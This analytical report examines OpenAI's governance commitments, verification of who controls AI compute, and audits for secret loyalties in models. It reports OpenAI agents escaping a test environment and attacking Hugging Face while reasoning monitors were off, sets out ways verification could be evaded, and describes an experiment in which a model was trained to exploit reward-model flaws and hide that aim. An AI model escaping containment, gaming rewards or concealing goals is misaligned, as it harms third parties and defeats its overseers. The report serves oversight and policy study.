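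The full review covers 20 commitments, and all four of its unfavourable verdicts concern duties that take judgement to assess. OpenAI may be keeping the promises that are easy to check and neglecting the rest. But critics did the grading, and they have more room to disapprove when a duty is vague, which could partly explain the pattern.

In eight of the 20 cases, the reviewers presumed compliance only because nothing public contradicted it. Bonta can see more than they can. OpenAI must send him the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and its leaders must be available to meet his office regularly. He can also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the transactions that require notice. The public therefore has to trust him to use this access. The 21 days' notice doesn't give him a veto, but it gives him time to go to court.

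OpenAI partly judges its own compliance with some of the duties. The company's board decides which of its directors are independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

A duty with a deadline can still be ambiguous. The memorandum requires that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, an existing director had to leave the company's board, and a newly appointed director would not count. Delaware's summary omits "current" and requires only that two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board.

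### Does the nonprofit control the company in practice?

OpenAI filled the second seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, accepts that the appointment met the agreement's minimum requirement but says it did not meet the agreement's intent.

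The report card very probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. The report card's makers describe a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the sentence they quote from it closely matches the account of EyesOnOpenAI's letter in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition campaigned against OpenAI's original plan and wants Bonta to reopen the deal, so the report card is useful for leads and arguments but not as a neutral assessment.

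The Foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. To overrule the company, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to join them to form a majority of six. The two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

Both attorneys general accepted this overlap when they asked for only two exceptions, so OpenAI can fairly argue that it has kept the agreement it signed. It has been less open about how it protects the Foundation's independence, and did not respond when CalMatters asked for more detail about those safeguards in October 2025.

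The best public evidence that the Foundation can affect decisions is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. The committee evidently does more than approve whatever management proposes. But Kolter also said that nobody had resisted these requests, so his testimony doesn't establish what would happen if management refused. Without the dates or lengths of the delays, an outsider also can't tell whether they significantly harmed OpenAI's business.

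However, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" in testimony and said that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain says this description doesn't match the oversight role in the agreements. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, a committee of part-time directors would depend on the company to tell it about problems.

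The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, traced the change in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its tax form for 2024, filed in November 2025, omitted "safely". The omission may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it is weaker evidence that its legal duties changed, because the memorandum ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not to its tax forms. The Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including safe development.

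### Did safety come first?

An incident in July 2026 tested OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The software that monitors the models' reasoning did not run on those evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack.

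These failures suggest poor oversight, but they are only modest evidence that anyone put profit first. Engineers who cared only about the mission could have misread the same warnings. To tell a mistake from a breach of the duty, an investigator would need to know who wanted to continue the tests, what they knew, and whether anyone raised commercial deadlines. The investigator would also need to know whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the earlier escapes, which is not publicly known. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

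In August, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of Astra, a model with potentially critical hacking abilities, and promised stronger safeguards. Concern for its mission could have motivated this, but so could worry about lawsuits and its reputation. The pause would be better evidence of the mission's influence if it had come before the attack became public.

OpenAI's beliefs about its mission make it still harder to separate that mission from the pursuit of revenue as a motive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, argue that a safer future is one where "power is broadly distributed". If wide access makes the world safer, releasing a product usually serves both the mission and revenue. The view may be sincere and even correct, but OpenAI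 can use it to defend almost any release as serving the mission.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping this promise could cost investors a great deal, so it would clearly distinguish a company governed by its mission from one governed by profit. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain how it has prepared to keep it. A detailed answer would be useful evidence, since it is hard to plan such a step without deciding what would trigger it.

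Regulators can make the judgement easier by comparing a company's conduct with its own written safety policy. They then need to judge only whether the company followed its rules, not what its directors valued. The method's weakness is that the company writes the rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, covers models it uses internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which largely covers models it releases to others. Not For Private Gain notes that breaking the narrower policy exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety law, SB 53, and questions OpenAI's commitment to the stronger promises that appear only in the older one.

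### What can a lawsuit reveal that disclosure does not?

A lawsuit can reveal information that a company chose not to put in its public reports. In a process called discovery, the company's opponent requests evidence, including emails and private messages that nobody wrote for publication, and a judge can order the company to hand it over. Witnesses also answer questions under oath, where a deliberate lie can be a crime.

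*Musk v. Altman* produced evidence about executives' outside interests that the share register of OpenAI would not contain. The *OpenAI Report Card* draws three main examples from the trial and related reporting:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras.
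- Altman held about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a fusion company, while OpenAI was in talks to buy power from it.
- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

The report card puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total, and calls the pattern "self-dealing". The stakes prove that some of OpenAI's leaders could profit personally from its contracts, but not that OpenAI overpaid or chose the wrong supplier. To decide that, a court would have to examine whether the people with stakes took part in the decision and whether directors without stakes had compared other offers. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not ban such deals. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policies.

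More seriously, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition thinks text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also suspects that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta while he was reviewing the deal. If so, the condition on his promise not to object might not have been met. This is only a suspicion, and OpenAI (2025) had insisted in a May 2025 letter to Bonta that an accurate account of the facts would show it to be "fully compliant with its legal obligations".

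The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust or kept gains that they should in fairness give up (unjust enrichment), as Musk alleged. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors got no further than the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims on that ground. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

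OpenAI therefore won the case, but no court has ruled on whether it kept to its mission. Regulators and journalists can still use the testimony, but they should bear in mind that two opposing sides selected it for their own purposes, and that the owner of a rival AI company led one of them.

Government investigators can demand documents without waiting for a trial. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission made its own demands in October. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered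 his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If OpenAI did respond that way, a subpoena may achieve little until a judge enforces it.

OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the state is singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also says OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

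### Who can enforce the mission?

The people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit generally can't sue to enforce it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In California, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. He can take a dispute under his memorandum with OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum doesn't specify a penalty for a breach, so the court would have to decide on a remedy.

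Other people have more limited rights to sue. California's nonprofit law lets a charity's directors and officers, and people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, sue over a breach of charitable trust. The attorney general can also authorise someone else to bring a case. Applying these rules to OpenAI may not be simple, because it operates in California but is a Delaware corporation.

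The Foundation owns well over the 2% a shareholder needs to sue over how the company's directors balance profit against the public interest, but most of the Foundation's directors sit on the board it would be suing. Microsoft also qualifies, but its multibillion-dollar stake gives it reason to prefer profit.

Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. Civic groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and to halt OpenAI's original restructuring, in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation. Musk asked Bonta to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta refused in April 2025, saying that Musk had not shown how this would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Musk's group had bid $97 billion for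 control of OpenAI two months earlier. Bonta's caution was reasonable, but it shows how much enforcement depends on one elected official, who has many other duties and whose state gains a great deal from the AI industry.

Bonta's own lawsuit names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. Its main charge is that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what the memorandum was supposed to prevent. But the laws cited on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance rather than charities. California probably chose these laws partly because it can win by proving that OpenAI endangered or misled the public, without proving that its directors put shareholders ahead of the mission. The state could therefore win without any court deciding whether the mission governs OpenAI.

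### Does a company's legal form change its conduct?

If a public mission governs decisions, companies with stronger legal commitments to one should behave differently from ordinary companies. Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), tests this by comparing the legal structures and conduct of three developers. Google is part of Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a capped-profit company, and then became a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately follow the market and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

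Her explanation is that building AI costs so much that every developer must satisfy investors, whatever its charter promises. The financial evidence for this pressure is strong. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But a company may resist the pressure, and these figures can't show whether it did so in any particular decision.

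A claim that three companies always favour money is also easy to contradict. The delays Kolter described are possible counterexamples, and so is Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Either might have served the company's long-term commercial interests, but if every costly decision counts as good business in the long run, no evidence could contradict the claim.

Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal form, especially since they differ in age, leadership and sources of money. Google can pay for AI research from advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from investors. If Anthropic behaved more cautiously than Google, its founders' views might be the reason. If the two behaved alike, Anthropic's greater need for money might be offsetting the effect of its structure. OpenAI's changes of form allow a comparison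 within one company, but its spending and commercial ambitions grew greatly over the same years.

The evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that a public-benefit structure does not reliably protect a mission from commercial pressure. The structure could still matter in rare cases, such as a decision to stop a dangerous release, and the attorneys general wrote OpenAI's safety duties for those cases. A better test would compare what companies did when safety and revenue clearly conflicted, using records made at the time. Most of those records are private, so researchers would need the companies or a court to help them get access.

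## Can outsiders confirm who commands the computing power?

Outsiders can learn a good deal about where large numbers of AI chips are and which companies own or rent them. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder, and finding out who ordered that work is harder still. All of this matters for operational control, which depends on compute as well as model weights.

Compute is easier to check than the other things a developer needs. Anyone with access can copy weights, data or code onto a disk, but chips are physical objects, few factories can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Electricity also leaves physical traces, but it has so many other uses that it reveals less about AI. For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes accounting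 for how large stocks of AI chips are used over time.

### Location, ownership, rental and command

A cloud company might own the chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a firm in Singapore. That firm's parent might have its headquarters in China, and an engineer somewhere else might decide what the chips run. Inspectors could count every chip at the site without learning anything about the firm that rents them.

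| Fact | Evidence that bears on it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspections, location signals | Who uses them from a distance |
| Who owns them | Sales and customs records, accounts | Who rents them |
| Who rents them | Cloud contracts, checks on the customer's owners | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Who decides what they run | Access logs, approval records, testimony | Whether that person was following orders |

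Command can also be temporary, as with the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX under a contract either side can cancel.

Blame is harder to assign when a forbidden job runs on rented chips, because the cloud company may have known about the job or may have been deceived. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. This is fair only if the company can see what its customers run, which some security features are designed to prevent.

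### Declared and undeclared uses

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, organisations with large amounts of compute confidentially declare which chips they own and what they used them for. A verifier then checks the declared uses and looks for undeclared ones.

A declaration of how computing power is used may be false, or it may accurately describe something that breaks the rules, such as releasing a model without a required safety test. Undeclared uses could be secret jobs in a known data centre or any work in a secret one. If the declared uses follow the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then all use of the computing power follows the rules.

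A violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, a secret job in a known data centre 80% of the time, and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. The whole system would then catch a violator about 30% of the time, and spending more on checking declarations would barely improve that.

The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. That spares universities and small companies from intrusive checks, but a small group running a stolen model on a few machines would probably escape detection. The scheme also doesn't cover who owns the AI companies, so anyone using its results would also need the share filings and contracts that show who controls the company making each declaration.

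### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which are different ways of collecting evidence. Each layer, if fully built, could by itself check both declared and undeclared uses of computing power.

**Security features inside the chips** would give the most detailed evidence. One existing feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record every job and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip. The signed record would be an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about what it is or what it is running. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier test a developer's model without the verifier seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried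 some of these versions in a pilot with Anthropic.

These features would probably not withstand a determined state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

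**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A verifier would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Both sides could inspect a simple tap much more easily than an AI chip, and some versions could be added to existing data centres. But engineers still have to develop suitable taps and the software to interpret the data. Capturing all the traffic would mean redesigning equipment that sits next to the chips or in the same package. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier can't read the sample unless the operator shares the key.

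**Analog sensors** measure properties such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If the chips use more power than the declared jobs need, they may be running undeclared work. The verifier would re-run random segments of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check that those jobs happened. The method is at the research stage. Its measurements are imprecise, and a developer might design data and code that make an invented job look genuine when the verifier repeats part of it.

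**Whistleblower programmes** rely on employees' willingness to report what they know, which depends heavily on how well the law protects them. **Interviews** can expose a violation even when nobody wants to report one, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. **National intelligence agencies** can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other side's cooperation.

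Verifiers could use all three of these human layers almost immediately, and people are more likely than power meters to reveal who gave an order. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to the first Gemini models, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. A small, loyal team could keep a project secret more easily, and such a team can do more as AI takes over engineering work. Outsiders can also seldom check intelligence findings, because agencies protect their sources.

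Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done. They based these judgments on published work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on a trial of the whole system.

The six layers may also be less independent than they seem. Taps and sensors in declared data centres cannot detect chips that never arrive there. To find those chips, a verifier would have to track them from the factory or rely on people who know about a hidden site. Tracking is particularly difficult for the millions of chips already in use, because nobody recorded their movements for this purpose.

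### Would the scheme work under harsher conditions?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. Under these conditions, a verifier who watched only the largest sites would miss too much.

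They are still fairly hopeful. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, which both sides have inspected and trust, to run confidential checks. They expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even after those five years.

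Their agreement with Baker and colleagues is weaker support than it might seem, because Miles Brundage is an author of both reports and both depend on equipment that engineers still have to develop and test against a capable opponent.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that giving inspectors more access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, though states might not let them in. Like Baker and colleagues, they would track chips through the supply chain, because they expect searches for secret data centres to be less reliable.

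One method that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needs no access to a developer's code. Inspectors could allow fast connections within each group of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection between that group and the outside world. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training. An outsider could then be fairly confident that the groups were not training a very large model together, without knowing who was using them or why. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, but say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

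### An accounting example

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips achieve 40% utilisation, meaning that 40% of their maximum speed goes into useful work. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The operator's declared jobs account for 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That leaves about 0.6 × 10^26, or a fifth of the total, unaccounted for, which equals the output of nearly 20,000 of the chips over the whole 90 days. It is also about six times the 10^25 training operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

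The result depends heavily on utilisation, which the verifier can measure far less accurately than it can count the chips and the days.

| Actual utilisation | Total operations | Unexplained by declared jobs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.5 × 10^26 | About none | About 0% |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.2 × 10^26 | 8% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 20% |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29% |

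An honest operator might have reached only 32% utilization because its chips often waited for data or restarted after faults. A verifier who assumed 40% would then wrongly accuse it of hiding a large job. But an operator that reached 40% could also claim 32% and hide a real job in the difference.

The verifier could test the claim by re-running part of a declared job on similar chips. If the job easily reaches 40%, the operator would need to explain why it reported only 32%. However, the operator could have secretly run a faster version of the code and given the verifier a deliberately wasteful one that also reaches only 32% in the test. The verifier therefore needs to know the best utilisation the job could have achieved at that site, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

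The chips' maximum speed can also mislead verifiers. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a verifier who used the 16-bit speed could underestimate the number of operations in a secret 8-bit job by about half.

This kind of accounting can therefore reveal a large diversion of compute, but it is poorly suited to finding a small tenant. A customer using 750 chips would take up less than 1% of this site's capacity, which is well within the uncertainty about utilisation.

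### Chip location checks

American interest in tracking chips comes mainly from concern about smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China. An earlier case involved routes through Thailand and Malaysia.

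Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring the inventory.

Much will depend on which method the department chooses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" on-site audits and does not require them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical objection to announced audits is sound, because an operator who knew the date could borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

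The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is weak evidence by itself.

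Nvidia provided better evidence on 30 November, when it said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It does not offer this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

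The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of a request can be at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away, which is too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip may just have a poor connection.

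The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer the location checks in place of the chip while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for remote location checks.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is still a small share, since Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found that the company had not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Outsiders also have to trust Nvidia, which sells the chips, runs the tracking service and loses business if it cuts off a customer. American officials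 may accept that, but a rival government would have little reason to.

### Checks on cloud customers

A company can use chips in another country without importing them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies and others from avoiding chip restrictions this way. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

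The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another listed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

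Suppliers must now ask foreign data centres who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier must resolve that red flag before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a stricter effect, in which the supplier will be legally presumed to know of a forbidden use.

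This improves on a system that recorded only the first buyer, but the evidence still comes largely from the companies under scrutiny. A data centre can honestly report the registered owner and still miss a side agreement. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several providers. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but separate providers may not know that they share a customer. Someone would have to compare their records to detect this.

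The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes earlier BIS advice that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

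### Watching data centres from above

Satellite images can show a new data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, often well before it opens. Analysts can use these to estimate how much electricity the site could draw, and from that roughly how many chips it could hold. Satellite images cannot show whether the racks are full, who rents the chips or what the chips are running.

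For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, including infrared ones, only as a supplement to their six layers. An operator could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. Hiding it would cost more and involve more people, which would increase the chance of a leak. Harack and colleagues similarly value satellites for showing the broad pattern of a country's investment in compute and power, but not for checking particular computations.

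Satellite images are more useful when inspectors can compare them with a declaration. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a site declared 10,000 chips but satellite images showed enough cooling for 100,000, inspectors would have a reason to visit it first. The operator might still have an innocent explanation, such as having installed extra cooling for future growth.

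### Who gave the order?

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, a signed record from the chips could prove that a certain program trained a certain model on certain data, but not who wanted it done. If the job started from an engineer's account, the record would be the same whether the engineer chose to run it, the chief executive insisted on it, or a thief had the password.

Multi-party authorisation would narrow this gap. The hardware would refuse to run a large job until several people had approved it. Baker and colleagues describe a related method, offline licensing, in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive signed permission. They suggest that enforcement through hardware could require several parties' approval, so that no one party could abuse the power to shut chips down. A system for approving ordinary jobs could work like this:

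1. Five people or organisations each hold a secret signing key.
2. Whoever wants to run a job submits its code, its data and a limit on chips and time.
3. Each keyholder who approves the job signs a digital fingerprint of that submission.
4. The chips run the job only if it matches the fingerprint and at least three valid signatures are attached.
5. The chips store the signatures with their record of the job.

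One executive could then no longer start a large training run alone, and an investigator would know whose keys had approved each run. A company could also require one particular signature. If OpenAI's safety committee held the required key for large deployments, it could halt a release in practice as well as having the legal right to do so.

A signature proves only that someone used a key. The keyholder may have signed under pressure, or without understanding the job. If the chief executive can dismiss all five keyholders, three signatures may amount to one person's decision, so an outsider would need to know who appoints and can dismiss them. Approval to deploy a model doesn't cover each instruction that people later give it, and those instructions could matter most in an attempt to seize power.

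The hardware is not ready. It would need to protect its keys from an owner who can take the chip apart, and current AI chips probably can't do that against a state. It would also need to check reliably that the running job is the one the keyholders approved, even when someone has disguised the code or the weights. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. The system would also need spare keyholders, or an attacker could stop all legitimate work by disabling a few keyholders.

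Control of the chip's system software is another weakness. The manufacturer normally decides which versions a chip will accept, so it could issue an update that removes the need for signatures, or a government could order it to. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give a verifier that authority instead, but the verifier could then change the rules for every chip in the system.

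## Can testing show whom an AI model serves?

Records of who approved a training run don't show whom the finished model favours. If someone tampered with its training, the model may have a secret loyalty that neither the board nor the engineers who control the chips know about.

A foreign state or a junior engineer could do this, but *AI-enabled coups* argues that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give one reason, which is that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. An audit may therefore need to investigate the people who would normally commission it.

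### Open priorities, accidental biases and secret loyalties

Some loyalties are public. Developers publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how a model should behave and whose instructions come first. A company could use one to tell its model to favour the company's products. Customers might dislike the rule, but they could read it, test whether the model follows it, and go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties.

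A model can also favour someone by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same authors as the position paper, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

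Kwon and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for hidden favouritism that someone caused deliberately. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* also counts accidents, such as a badly designed training reward that leaves a model loyal to the chief executive. Behaviour alone can't show whether a loyalty was deliberate or accidental. Grok's answers would have looked the same if somebody at xAI had planned them, so an investigator would need training records and staff testimony to establish intent.

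Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias fairly easy to detect, because a model that leans towards a government's views will do so whenever someone asks about them. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be.

### What an auditor can examine

| What the auditor examines | What it adds | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Favours that the model does in the situations tested | Situations nobody thought to test |
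| Internal workings | Concepts the model uses but doesn't mention, and their effect on its answers | Whether a concept reflects loyalty or ordinary knowledge of a person |
| Training data | Where a behaviour came from, sometimes before anyone has seen it | Harmful examples that look innocent, and data the developer withheld |
| Record of how developers built the model | Who changed the data, code or weights, and when | False or incomplete logs |

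A black-box audit covers only a model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to examine the model's internal workings needs the weights, or a developer willing to run the analysis. Access to the training data requires separate permission, and many outside auditors get neither kind of access. The record of how the model was built is most useful once an auditor has found odd behaviour, because it can link that behaviour to a particular change and the user account that made it.

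### Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find a hidden aim that researchers had deliberately given a model. One group trained the model, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it.

The hidden aim concerned reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that a reward model might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which was good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

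Each team first explored the model freely. The organisers then gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its underlying cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. Those three found the answer, but the fourth did not.

The successful teams used several methods. Some talked to the model and listed its odd behaviors, or had it rate its own character (its rating for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10). When auditors wrote the first words of the model's answer, the rest sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then read the full list there, or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

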